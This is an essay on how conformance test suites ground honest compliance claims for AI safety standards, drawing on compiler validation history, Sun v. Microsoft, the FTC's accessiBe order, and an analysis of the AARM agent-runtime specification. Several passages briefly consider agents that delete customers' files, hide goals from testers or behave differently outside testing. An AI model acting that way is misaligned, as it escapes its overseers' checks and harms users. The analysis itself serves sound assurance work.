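# Conformance suites as the basis for honest claims of compliance with AI safety standards

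## Conformance, compliance and the test suite

A compliance claim is a public statement that a named product or organisation meets a named standard or law. For example, a company might say on its website that its platform for running AI agents complies with standard X. This is true only if standard X contains requirements that a platform can meet or miss, and the platform meets every one that applies to it. The usual tool for checking such a claim in software is a conformance suite, a set of tests, each with an expected result and traced to a requirement of the standard. Testers run the suite against the product, and each failed test points to a requirement that the product does not meet.

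### From the standard to the tests

A standard is a published document that sets common rules for many products. A requirement is a statement in the standard that a product must meet, usually marked "shall" or "MUST". For example, "The platform shall record every action that an agent takes" is a requirement. "The platform should keep its records in a readable form" is a recommendation, so a platform with unreadable records could still comply.

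Few products need everything in a large standard, so the standard's conformance clause sets out which requirements an implementation (a product built to the standard) must meet to conform. *Conformance Testing*, a paper by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats stated criteria for conformance as a precondition for conformance testing. It also describes how a clause can divide a standard into levels and profiles. Levels are nested, so level 2 contains all of level 1 and adds to it, while a profile is a subset chosen for one community of users. From here on, "conformance level" refers to both, and means any named subset of a standard's requirements that a product may claim on its own.

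How much a compliance claim tells a buyer depends heavily on whether it states the level of the standard that was met. The 1968 American standard for COBOL, a programming language for business, had a nucleus and seven modules, each with two or more levels. In some modules the lowest level was empty, so the minimum standard COBOL consisted of the low levels of the nucleus and two modules, according to the US Air Force Electronic Systems Division's *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970). A compiler (the program that translates source code into something a machine can run) could therefore count as standard whether it had all seven modules or lacked five of them, including sorting and random file access. A buyer who needed sorting would have had to ask for the level.

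The clause should also cover features that a vendor adds. Gray and colleagues report two policies. The standard for the programming language Ada forbade extensions, a policy they call strict conformance. More commonly, a standard permits extensions provided that the standard functions still work exactly as specified. Under the second policy, the agent platform could add a tool for searching its records, but a switch that stopped it from recording some actions would break the requirement.

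A test assertion links a requirement to its test. It is a statement, derived from the requirement, that is true of every conforming product and that someone can check. *Test Assertions Guidelines Version 1.0* (2013), from the software standards consortium OASIS, illustrates the idea with an imaginary "widget". One sentence of the widget specification requires a medium-size widget to use exactly one AA battery and have a red button on top. That sentence yields two assertions, because a widget could satisfy one half and fail the other. For the agent platform, an assertion might be "When an agent calls an external tool, the log contains an entry for that call." Writing this assertion raises a question that the original sentence left open, which is whether a failed call is also an "action".

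A test case then checks the assertion. A scripted agent makes five tool calls, one of which fails, and the expected result is five log entries. If failed calls count under the standard, a platform that writes four entries fails. *What is this thing called Conformance?*, a 2001 NIST bulletin, describes a suite as the test software together with the procedures for running the tests and documentation detailed enough for someone else to repeat them and get the same result.

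Some standards also have a reference implementation, a product that conforms by definition. Test writers use it to generate expected results and to check the suite itself, since a test that the reference implementation fails is probably faulty. Gray and colleagues consider a reference implementation most valuable early in a testing programme.

These tests search for failures, a method NIST calls falsification testing. An error shows that the product does not conform. Finding no errors across a larger and more varied set of inputs gives more confidence that the product conforms, but never proves it.

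### What conformance tests leave out

Conformance testing is a neutral way to judge a product against the criteria in a standard, and Gray and colleagues are emphatic that it does not rank products. A conformance suite can include performance tests, which measure things like speed, and robustness tests, which measure how a product copes with bad conditions, but only where the standard sets the criterion. If standard X requires a log entry within one second of the action, a timing test belongs in the suite. If it sets no time limit, a platform that takes an hour to write the entry conforms just as well as a fast one. The Air Force's COBOL suite followed the same rule, and its designers did not try to distinguish efficient compilers from inefficient ones.

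AI developers mostly publish benchmark scores. A benchmark can show that one model refuses more harmful requests than another, but neither score shows conformance unless a standard sets a required rate and a way to measure it. A vendor's ordinary in-house tests check a product against the vendor's own specification, whereas conformance testing, according to a Simon Fraser University course page, uses a broader standard shared by many different systems.

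### Conformance, conformity and compliance

The terms "conformance", "conformity" and "compliance" overlap confusingly. OASIS's *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology* (2000) treats "conformance" and "conformity" as synonyms for fulfilling all specified requirements. Gray and colleagues note that "conformity" had by then largely replaced "conformance" in the documents of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The current international vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), issued by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It does not define "conformity" and leaves "compliance" out of its scope.

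The Ada Validation Facility, which tested Ada compilers, distinguished compliance from conformity more sharply. Its *Validation Summary Report* (1991) defines "compliance" as the ability to pass a particular version of the test suite, and "conformity" as fulfilling all the requirements. Testers can observe compliance directly but can only infer conformity. The distinction is a good one, but hardly anybody now uses the words that way, and a company that announces "compliance" today rarely means that it passed a particular version of a test suite.

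From here on, "conformance" means that a product meets the requirements of a standard. "Compliance" refers either to a claim of conformance or to meeting a law. "Conformity" appears only in fixed phrases from ISO and European law, mainly "conformity assessment", which means any activity that determines whether requirements are met.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

Testing is one of several kinds of conformity assessment, although NIST's 2001 bulletin uses "conformity assessment" to mean conformance testing. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, testing determines one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Inspection is an examination of the object, which may rest on professional judgement where the requirements are general. An audit gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements. For the agent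 platform, a tester would run the scripted agent and count log entries. An inspector might examine the logging code, and an auditor might ask for the company's logging policy and evidence that staff follow it. The auditor could be satisfied even if the platform was still dropping every fifth entry.

Certification is a statement about the outcome of an assessment and does not itself examine anything. ISO/IEC calls any such statement an attestation, which is a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Neither definition mentions testing. NIST's bulletin has a stricter scheme for software, in which certification requires validation (a run of the official suite in a prescribed manner), so neither can exist without a suite. Outside such a scheme, a reader cannot tell from the word "certified" whether anybody ran a test.

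The remaining distinction is who does the assessment. In first-party assessment, it is the organisation that provides the product or is itself under assessment. In second-party assessment, it is somebody with an interest as a user, such as a purchaser, and ISO/IEC also includes regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party assessment. The parties can also share the work, as when a vendor runs a public suite and a customer repeats the run before buying.

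### Three kinds of AI safety standard

People apply the phrase "AI safety standard" to at least three kinds of document, and the vendor's sentence means something different for each.

Some AI safety standards are management-system standards, which govern how an organisation runs its processes. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, on the management of AI within an organisation. Its requirements apply to the company, so the claim "our agent platform complies with ISO/IEC 42001" wrongly applies them to a product. Other standards set requirements for how a system behaves, as IEEE 7001 does with its levels of transparency for autonomous systems. A product can comply with these, but a system built on a language model may behave differently each time a tester tries it. The third kind is the technical specification for a component, such as ISO/IEC 24970 on event logging in AI systems. These specifications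 most closely resemble the documents for which engineers first wrote conformance suites, because a test can determine whether a log entry contains a required field.

A single vendor may deal with all three. It can have a well-run safety process and a correctly formatted log and still ship an agent that deletes a customer's files.

### Suites before AI

The first conformance suites in computing date from the 1960s and tested compilers. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* (Hogan, Carnahan and colleagues, 2001) traces them to a purchasing problem in the US government. Makers of COBOL compilers often implemented only the features they chose, or implemented features incorrectly, so a program that ran under one compiler might not run under another. The Department of Defense began writing tests for COBOL and Fortran, and Grace Hopper supervised the development of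 COBOL validation routines in the Navy.

Contractors built the Air Force's system between August 1967 and January 1969. The system generated test programs for whichever parts of the COBOL standard a user chose. The user then compiled and ran the programs, and each test compared the actual result with the expected one. The designers worked from the standard alone, so the behavior of existing compilers did not influence the tests. They wrote no tests with erroneous statements, because such tests would have stopped the compilation or caused errors that were hard to trace. This left a large gap, because the suite could not show that a compiler accepted invalid programs.

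The Ada suite, which appeared in 1983 according to AdaCore's *Timeline of Ada*, closed that gap with a class of tests made up of programs with illegal code that a compiler had to detect. These are must-fail tests, in which the input contains a known defect and the product passes only if it rejects that input. Some of the programs also contained legal code that the compiler must not flag, so a compiler could not pass by rejecting everything.

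By 1991 the suite had grown to 4,170 tests. When the Ada Validation Facility tested a compiler from the Verdix Corporation that year, 3,807 of them applied. Another 270 did not, mostly because they needed more numerical precision than the compiler supported, and the testing authority had withdrawn the other 93 as faulty. Verdix passed, and the claims made about its compliance were more careful than most of those made about AI products. The certificate had an expiry date. The Facility restricted the result to the computers, operating systems and compiler versions named in its report, and its signatories declined to warrant that the compiler had no other nonconformities. Verdix itself declared only that it knew of no deliberate deviations from the standard.

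The National Bureau of Standards took over the COBOL and Fortran work from the Department of Defense. Both before and after it was renamed NIST, it ran testing services that issued certificates. Hogan and colleagues credit this work with improving both compilers and standards. They say experience with the suites led standards committees to write more definite specifications and leave less for implementers to define.

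POSIX, a family of standards for the interface between programs and an operating system, later acquired a companion standard on test methods. NIST's *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999) uses POSIX to explain why nobody tests everything. One part of POSIX has about 37 distinct error conditions, and one error can affect the detection of another, so an exhaustive test would have to cover 2^37 (about 137 billion) combinations. The companion standard therefore also defines "thorough" testing, which covers every aspect of a function but not every permutation.

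Around 2000 the practice became less formal. NIST and OASIS offered a suite of more than 2,000 test files for XML, a format for structured documents. Developers could run the tests themselves and fix what failed, without a laboratory or certificate. Sun Microsystems, however, required companies to pass its compatibility tests for the programming language Java before they could put the "Java Compatible" logo on a product. Sun's lawsuit against Microsoft involved this requirement.

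## Why a compliance claim needs a test behind it

A company may be right that its untested product complies with a standard, but neither the company nor its customers can know until somebody checks. A compliance claim can therefore be true even when the company isn't entitled to make it, and the case for testing depends on this distinction.

### The argument in steps

Suppose a vendor announces that its agent platform complies with standard X.

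1. The claim is true only if the platform meets every requirement of standard X that applies to it.
2. A platform can meet or miss a requirement only if there are criteria for meeting it. If standard X gives no criteria, the claim has no settled truth value. Two competent engineers could agree on every fact about the platform and still disagree about whether it complies.
3. If standard X does give criteria, the platform either meets them or does not, whether or not anybody has checked.
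4. A vendor that makes the claim in public leads customers to believe that it has grounds for the claim.
5. If nobody has checked the platform against the criteria, the vendor has no such grounds.
6. A vendor that makes the claim without a check therefore misleads its customers, even if the platform happens to comply.
7. Where a requirement concerns what software does when it runs, the check is normally a test.

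Some compliance claims can be settled even when a requirement is vague. If standard X requires "adequate" logging, a platform that keeps no log fails on any reading, and the claim that it complies is false. It is less clear whether a platform that logs most actions complies. Since a compliance claim covers all the applicable requirements, one vague requirement can leave the whole claim unsettled, even for a platform that meets thirty-nine precise ones. A regulator or a court can resolve this by stating what counts as adequate, and the parties to a contract can do the same, but only between themselves.

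An honest claim here means one that the speaker's evidence supports. A product manager who sincerely believes that her platform complies with standard X is not lying when she says so, but she is misleading customers if she knows that nobody has checked and can expect them to assume that somebody has. She could avoid this by writing that the company designed the platform to meet the standard but has not yet tested it.

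### True claims and honest claims

The argument supports the conclusion that no compliance claim is honest without a test behind it, but not the stronger conclusion, easily confused with it, that every untested claim is untrue.

The strong thesis conflicts with step 3. Suppose the developers wrote the logging code carefully and the platform has recorded every action since its release, but nobody has tested it. The platform already complies. A test next month would give the vendor better evidence without changing the platform. On the strong thesis, two identical copies of the platform could differ in compliance only because somebody had tested one of them.

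The strong thesis probably appeals to people partly because it resembles a correct statement, that no compliance claim is settled as true without criteria that somebody could check. That statement is a demand on the people who write standards, whereas the weak thesis is a demand on those who make claims.

The strong thesis holds where the claim is itself about a test. A mark that means "this product has passed" is false on any untested product.

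Critics of a vendor also have to distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. If they discover that the vendor never tested its platform, they can fairly call its compliance claim unsupported. They can call it false only if they can identify a requirement that the platform fails to meet.

### The ISO/IEC rule on verifiability

ISO and IEC tell drafters of standards to include only requirements that can be verified. This rule appears under the heading "Verifiability" in the ninth edition of their *Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021). The same document defines a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and anyone who claims conformance must meet those criteria without deviation.

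The clause also bars drafters from using phrases such as "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", which ISO/IEC regards as subjective. They may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace such a test, and guarantee conditions do not belong in a standard because they are commercial or contractual.

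Both prohibitions would exclude sentences that people might well want in an AI safety standard. "The system shall be sufficiently robust" is subjective. "The agent shall operate for ten years without causing a serious accident" is precise enough, but it concerns reliability, and a ten-year trial is not reasonably short. A committee could replace either sentence with something narrower, such as a minimum refusal rate on a named set of harmful requests, which would be verifiable but would guarantee much less. The rule's drawback is that some of the properties people care about most cannot become requirements until somebody works out how to verify them.

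When specifying every aspect of a complex product's performance would be impractical, ISO/IEC allows a standard to instead require the supplier to list performance data, measured in a way the standard lays down. This somewhat resembles AI developers' practice of publishing tables of benchmark scores. However, ISO/IEC doesn't allow this approach for health and safety requirements, so an AI safety standard could make only limited use of it.

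The rule applies only to people who draft ISO and IEC documents. Legislators and companies that write their own safety frameworks can still demand "appropriate" measures. ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements, so a vendor that claims to comply with one has no requirements to meet.

### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

Once a standard has verifiable requirements, testers can begin falsification testing, which means looking for failures in an implementation. Gray and colleagues present this as second best to proving that the implementation is correct, consistent and complete with respect to its specification. They consider such a proof generally impossible for any nontrivial specification in natural language.

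A conforming product passes every correct test, so a product that fails one does not conform. Passing is weaker evidence, because a faulty product can pass if the tests miss its fault. For example, an agent platform that loses log entries only when two agents act at the same moment would pass any number of tests that use a single agent.

A failed test is evidence of non-compliance only if the test follows correctly from the requirement and the requirement applies to the product. The Ada authority withdrew 93 faulty tests from its suite because they did not meet the first condition. Both conditions can lead to long arguments, as Sun and Microsoft found.

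The more often a conformance suite fails faulty products, the more confidence a pass should add. Suppose a buyer initially thinks a platform is equally likely to conform or not, and that a conforming platform always passes. If only 10% of nonconforming platforms would pass, a pass raises the probability of conformance to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If 80% of them would pass, the probability rises only to about 56%. These numbers are invented, and a buyer will rarely know the real ones, but the example shows why a pass is uninformative without some knowledge of the suite. A vendor also learns very little from passing an easy suite it wrote for itself.

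A vendor can honestly say that it ran a suite that would probably have exposed important failures, that the named version of the product passed, and that it knows of no requirement the product misses. It cannot honestly say that testing proved conformance, because a pass is never proof. The vendor needs to state what it knows because engineers often know about faults that the suite does not cover, and a vendor that knows of such faults cannot honestly rely on the pass. Verdix, for example, declared that it knew of no deliberate deviations from the standard in its Ada compiler. These statements do not cover properties that tests tend to miss altogether, such as behaviour that appears only outside testing.

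A vendor can also be honest about a product that failed some tests. Gray and colleagues describe a certificate that states only that testers ran the whole suite and what errors they found, so that each purchaser can decide which errors matter. A stricter body would certify only products with no errors. Gray and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an error-free product might receive a two-year certificate and a product with errors a one-year certificate. The second vendor would then have to fix the errors before renewal.

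### Sun v. Microsoft

Sun Microsystems developed the programming language Java so that programmers could write a program once and run it on any operating system. It licensed the technology to other companies, including Microsoft in March 1996. According to Judge Mary Schroeder (1999), who later heard an appeal in the companies' legal dispute, Microsoft agreed to pay $3.75 million a year. Microsoft could display Sun's "Java Compatible" mark, but only on products that passed Sun's compatibility tests. The test suite grew from about 300 tests in January 1996 to more than 8,000 in February 1997.

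Judge Ronald Whyte recounts the start of the dispute in his 1998 opinion in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*. Microsoft released its web browser Internet Explorer 4.0 on 30 September 1997. It displayed Sun's "Java Compatible" mark near the browser's logo on its website, on the CD-ROM packaging and on the web page for a related kit for Java developers. By displaying the mark, Microsoft claimed that both products complied. Sun ran them through its conformance suite within a week, and both failed. Sun notified Microsoft on 7 October and sued the same day. Microsoft replied three weeks later that both products complied fully with the contract and that it would keep using the mark.

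Much of the evidence came from a single check, the Signature Test, which looks for anything a licensee has added, removed or changed in Java's standard public programming interfaces. These have to be the same everywhere if programs are to run everywhere. Internet Explorer produced about 900 errors, but 792 of them came from one missing component, which Microsoft was entitled to leave out of the browser if it made the component available to the public separately. The remaining hundred or so were harder to excuse, and Microsoft attributed them to deliberate changes that it said the contract allowed. The browser also failed all 239 tests for the Java Native Interface, which connects Java programs to code written for a particular operating system. Microsoft had left this out as well, and argued that it had never agreed to include it.

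Microsoft appeared to accept that Sun's results were accurate, but argued that its products complied under the terms of the contract. It said Sun had used the wrong version of the suite, because the new version of Java was not fully compatible with the old one. It also said it did not have to pass every test, since Sun had accepted some failures in Internet Explorer 3.0. Whyte disagreed, because Sun had made Microsoft fix two of the fifteen failures in that version, which suggested that a licensee had to pass every test unless Sun agreed otherwise. For version 4.0, Microsoft had not given Sun the chance to review the results before release.

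On 24 March 1998 Whyte issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. It barred Microsoft from using the mark on either product until that product passed the tests for the version of Java inside it. Microsoft had thirty days to remove the mark from its websites and either withdraw the copies on sale or cover the mark on them. Sun had to put up $1 million as security in case the injunction proved wrong. Microsoft (1998) announced that it would obey but still expected the court to find it in full compliance with the contract.

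Sun claimed trademark infringement under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. It had to show that Microsoft was using the mark without authorisation and that this use was likely to confuse consumers. Microsoft argued that consumers did not know exactly what the mark meant. Whyte answered that, whatever else it meant, it indicated Sun's approval, and Sun had not approved these products. The test failures mattered because they made the use unauthorised. Whyte did not need to decide whether "Java Compatible" was a false description of the software. A vendor that writes "complies with standard X" without using a licensed logo would not face this particular claim.

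Whyte also made no final findings. A preliminary injunction requires only that the plaintiff is likely to win, or has raised serious questions and has more to lose than the defendant. Whyte thought Sun would probably win on the Signature Test, but on the Java Native Interface he found only a serious question about whether Sun's tests were appropriate under the contract.

The rest of the litigation concerned whether Microsoft could distribute incompatible Java software at all. Sun added a copyright claim, and Whyte granted a second, broader injunction in November 1998. Schroeder and two other appeal judges vacated it in August 1999. They agreed that significant evidence supported Sun's reading of the contract, but Whyte had not determined whether the compatibility terms limited the copyright licence or were separate promises. Breaking a separate promise would breach the contract without infringing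 the copyright. Directions on Microsoft (2000) reported that Whyte then reinstated the injunction on the basis of unfair competition instead of copyright. None of this affected the order about the mark, which Microsoft had not appealed.

Sun and Microsoft settled in 2001. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java*, they agreed to a permanent injunction against Microsoft's use of the mark, and Sun terminated the licence. No court made a final finding that Internet Explorer failed to comply.

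Even so, the suite made the disagreement much more specific. The companies largely agreed on which tests the browser had failed and argued about which of those it had to pass. Without the suite, they could have argued indefinitely about whether the browser was "compatible" in general.

### The accessiBe order

The accessiBe case concerned a plainly worded claim about an AI product, accessiBe's accessWidget, a plug-in that was supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. The relevant standard was the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. WCAG has objectively testable criteria, grouped into three cumulative conformance levels called A, AA and AAA. For example, one criterion requires that a visitor can operate all of a site's content using only a keyboard.

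The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law on deceptive advertising, investigated accessiBe's claims to its customers. In advertisements collected in the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that the plug-in could make any website compliant with no manual work. It said that one line of code would meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately and that AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. The plug-in was also supposed to rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant as the content changed. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

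The FTC alleged that "in a number of instances" websites with the plug-in failed criteria at levels A and AA. It relied on manual testing because accessibility experts say no automated tool can determine on its own whether a site meets the standard. Screen readers, which read a page aloud for blind users, reportedly announced a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and a five-star rating as a "previous" button. Some forms trapped keyboard users in a search box. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested by hand, which would mean the company had evidence against its claim while it was still making it.

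Because accessiBe made its claim about any website, one failing site is enough to refute it. The complaint does not give the number of websites tested or the proportion that failed, so we cannot tell from it how well the plug-in usually worked. That would be a serious gap if the claim had been about most websites.

In its published response, accessiBe rejected the allegations. It said that they rested largely on outdated information from 2019 to 2022, that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors, and that the FTC's testing methods may have been flawed. An outsider would struggle to settle this dispute. Unlike Sun and Microsoft, the two sides had no common test suite, and the complaint identifies the websites mainly by industry and does not include a procedure that somebody else could repeat.

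According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Accessibility Software Provider Settles FTC Allegations* (2025), the FTC brought its case against accessiBe under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The FTC charged that accessiBe's compliance claims were false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representations were made". A claim is unsubstantiated if the company lacked adequate evidence for it when it made the claim, even if a later test shows that the claim was true all along. This closely matches the weak thesis, under which a company can go wrong by making a true claim that it has no grounds for.

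The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, describes adequate evidence in more detail. accessiBe may claim that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. This means tests, analyses, research, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The company must also rely on this evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep the evidence, and any tests or complaints that call it into question, for five years after it last publishes the claim.

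The FTC also ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million and to tell customers, before they pay, that the plug-in does not fix pages on outside domains that do not use it. The order lasts for at least 20 years. It also settled charges that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent, so the payment was not only for the compliance claims. Replying to a member of the public who wanted a larger payment, the FTC (2025) pointed to the rest of the order, including the requirement that accessiBe have evidence before making claims about WCAG.

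accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, and the FTC's formal findings cover only the identity of the two accessiBe companies, the Commission's jurisdiction and the public interest in the proceeding. The allegations about failed websites count as true only if the FTC later has to go to court to collect its money, for example in a bankruptcy. The order is therefore poor evidence of how accessWidget performed, though it is good evidence of what the FTC expects from a company that advertises compliance.

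### Audit, inspection and reasoned argument

The FTC's definition of competent evidence includes analyses, studies and other expert evidence as well as tests. Conformity assessment likewise includes inspection and audit as well as testing. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rule, requirements need only be verifiable, and the rule mentions test methods only for stability, reliability and lifetime. One could therefore object that the argument shows the need for some kind of check, which need not be a test.

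The objection is correct about requirements that do not concern a product's behaviour. If a management-system standard requires a company to appoint somebody to review AI incidents, an auditor can check the appointment and the minutes of the reviews, but running the company's software would not help. Nearly all the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 are of this kind, so an honest claim to meet it needs an audit.

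It also holds for some requirements about how a manufacturer makes a product. ISO/IEC says that inspecting the manufacturing process may be necessary for pressure vessels, for example, but treats such cases as exceptions. Drafters should usually leave out the manufacturing process and specify tests on the final product. They should also state requirements in terms of performance wherever they can, so a standard for tables would specify how much load a table must withstand rather than require four wooden legs. ISO/IEC concedes that this approach can make testing complicated, slow and expensive.

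Reasoned argument can be better than testing when a requirement covers every possible case. Suppose standard X requires that an agent never send data outside the company's network. Ten thousand clean test runs would not rule out a violation on the next one. An engineer who shows that the agent runs on a machine with no outside connection has a much stronger case. Similarly, if a requirement is written in mathematical form, a computer-checked proof can cover every input. Gray and colleagues' pessimism about proof concerns specifications in natural language. For a mathematical specification, the main remaining doubt would be whether it captures what the original sentence meant.

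The weak thesis needs revising in light of these examples. An honest compliance claim needs a suitable check for each requirement, and it must be a check that the product could have failed. A meeting where managers agree that their platform is safe is not such a check, but an audit is one if the auditor would have reported a missing incident review.

The objection is much weaker for requirements about what software does when it runs. An auditor who reads a logging policy learns only what the company intends. Inspecting the code helps with ordinary software, but much less with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like source code. Reasoned arguments about behaviour usually depend on tests too. A vendor might argue that its agent cannot delete customers' files because a filter blocks every deletion command. That argument is only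 as good as the evidence that the filter recognises every such command, and the obvious way to get some evidence is to test the filter on a few hundred deletion commands.

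## Deciding whether a standard can be tested

Most AI safety standards contain some requirements that a test can verify, others that need an audit, and a few that nobody knows how to check. A vendor therefore has to assess each requirement separately before deciding what to claim.

### Sorting the requirements

Sorting the requirements works best when two readers who know the technology start separately. Someone who has already pictured a test for a requirement tends not to notice that the text allows a different test.

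1. Read the conformance clause and list every requirement that applies at the level the vendor wants to claim. Look outside the main list too, because drafters sometimes put a "must" in an introduction or an annex.
2. Split compound requirements until each part could fail on its own, as OASIS did with its widget.
3. Ask who or what has to meet each requirement. If it is the organisation, the requirement concerns a process and needs an audit.
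4. If it is the product, each reader writes down an observation that would show a failure. If the two answers agree, the requirement is testable as written.
5. If the answers differ, work out what is missing. Usually it is a threshold, such as a time limit or an error rate, but it can also be a definition or a set of agreed examples. If adding it would bring the readers together, the requirement is testable once someone supplies it.
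6. If no addition would help, because no known method would catch most of the failures, the requirement is not checkable for now.

Suppose standard X defines "action" and requires the agent platform to record every action an agent takes. This requirement can be tested as written. If the tests find no failures, the vendor can claim that a named version passed the tests for this requirement and that the vendor knows of no failure.

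The requirement "The platform shall record actions promptly" cannot be tested without a time limit. If the standard gives none, the vendor can choose one second, test against it, and claim that the platform records each action within one second, stating that it set this limit itself. The vendor should not shorten this claim to "meets the promptness requirement", because a customer might have had ten milliseconds in mind. It also matters who sets the limit, because a standards committee can set one for everybody, whereas a vendor has an incentive to choose one that its product already meets.

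An auditor has to check a requirement such as "The company shall review its logs every month." The resulting compliance claim should name the organisation, the activities audited and the date of the audit, and it should not mention the product's behaviour.

No known method can verify that an agent meets the requirement "The agent shall have no hidden goals." Testers might find a hidden goal by chance, which would refute a claim of compliance, but no existing test would reliably expose an agent that hid its goals well. The vendor can describe what it did to prevent hidden goals and what its tests found, but it cannot honestly claim to meet the requirement. If a standard makes even one such requirement mandatory, the vendor cannot honestly claim to comply with the whole standard. It would have to claim a conformance level that omits the requirement, or list the requirements it did check.

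If the vendor tests a narrower substitute, such as a refusal rate, for an untestable requirement, its claim has to be about the substitute. The sorting of requirements into testable and untestable should also be dated, since a new measurement method can make an untestable requirement testable.

### AARM: a specification for agent actions

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is a specification for software that sits between an AI agent and the tools it uses. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) sets out version 1.0 under the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security. The software intercepts each action the agent proposes and checks it against a policy. It then allows the action, blocks it, modifies it, asks a human or postpones the decision. It also writes a receipt recording what happened.

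The specification has nine requirements. The first six, marked MUST, make up a level called AARM Core. The other three are marked SHOULD, but the conformance clause says a product has to satisfy all nine to claim AARM Extended. A reader who went by the keywords alone would wrongly think that AARM Extended didn't require the last three.

Requirement R6 can be checked with a test whose result two testers would rarely disagree about. It requires every receipt to be cryptographically bound to an agent identity, in a way that others can verify and that uniquely identifies the agent. A tester could give two agents separate signing keys and have each send an email. The first agent's receipt should verify only against that agent's key. The tester then changes the name on that receipt to the second agent's and tries to verify it again. This is a must-fail test, so the platform passes only if verification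 rejects the altered receipt.

Testers could still disagree about which document they were testing against. In a longer paper, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), Errico wants each action tied not only to the agent but also to the human user, service account, session and role, and wants checks that none of these identities has expired or lost its authorisation. A platform that identified only the agent could pass R6 but fall well short of what the paper describes.

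R3 needs judgement. It requires the system to evaluate each action against a policy that considers both the action and its alignment with the agent's stated intent, meaning the task the agent received at the start. One part of this is testable as written, namely whether the policy considers the task at all. Under a policy that should treat the two cases differently, the tester proposes the same deletion in a session where the user asked for a deletion and in one where the user asked for a summary.

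It is much harder to test whether the system judges alignment correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up the user's test data from yesterday. Deleting the records clearly fits the request if they all carry a "test" label. But if half of them have no label, two competent engineers could disagree, and R3 gives them no way to settle the disagreement. This part becomes testable once someone supplies a set of requests and actions with agreed answers, plus a required rate of agreement.

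Errico's definition of intent at least gives testers a text to compare the action with. Errico concedes that observers see a model's inputs and outputs but cannot reliably determine its intent, so testers could not check a requirement about what the model was really trying to do. But the definition also makes R3 a rather weak requirement. A platform that blocked deletions whenever the request lacked the word "delete" would arguably satisfy it. A vendor that passes the first test can claim that its platform takes the stated task into account, but not that it stops misaligned actions.

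Here is one way to sort all nine:

| Requirement | Group | The check, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| R1: intercept every action before it runs | Testable as written | Try every route to a tool; one action that gets past is a failure |
| R2: keep context about the task and earlier actions | Testable as written | Forbid outside email after the agent reads personal data, then try it with and without the reading |
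| R3: consider alignment with stated intent | Partly testable as written | Agreed examples and a required rate of agreement |
| R4: support five possible decisions | Testable as written | Write a policy for each decision and trigger it |
| R5: tamper-evident receipts | Testable as written | Alter a receipt; verification must reject it |
| R6: receipts bound to an agent identity | Testable as written | Swap the identity; verification must reject it |
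| R7: flag drift from the original task | Needs a threshold | A measure of distance and the level that triggers a flag |
| R8: export records in a standard format | Testable as written | Load the export into another company's tool |
| R9: give each action the least privilege it needs | Needs a threshold | An agreed list of the permissions that each action needs |

Six of the nine are testable as written, which is a good result for a standard about AI agents. However, R1 is hard to reconcile with another part of the specification. Errico recognises four architectures but notes that the one that hooks into the agent's development kit may miss actions that take other routes. R1 allows no exceptions, so a product could follow a recognised architecture and still fail R1.

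A more serious problem lies outside the numbered list. The section on threats states that a conformant implementation "must address" all eleven threats, but does not define what counts as addressing a threat. One of them is side-channel leakage, where somebody infers secrets from the timing or pattern of an agent's tool calls. No known test could rule out every such inference. If the "must" is a requirement rather than commentary, hardly anybody can honestly claim conformance at either level. The working group could settle this with one sentence saying which it is.

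Companies already claim conformance. Airia (2026), which sells a platform for managing AI agents, announced in August that it had achieved AARM conformance, which it said certifies that its gateway intercepts every agent-initiated action. Testing can support that claim but cannot prove that the gateway intercepts every action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page was still inviting members in November to help shape the conformance requirements and benchmarks, so anyone claiming conformance should at least name the version.

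### Standards for organisations

Sorting ISO/IEC 42001 is quicker, because nearly all of its requirements need an auditor to check them. For example, it requires an organisation to audit itself at planned intervals, and an outside auditor can compare the plan with the reports to see whether those audits took place. A company that passes can claim that its management system for a stated set of activities conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, and name the body that audited it.

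NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) contains no requirements that a company could comply with in the strict sense. It is voluntary guidance that describes desirable outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A company can say that it used the framework and explain how. A purchaser could turn parts of the framework into requirements by writing them into a contract, and those requirements would then need to be sorted in the same way.

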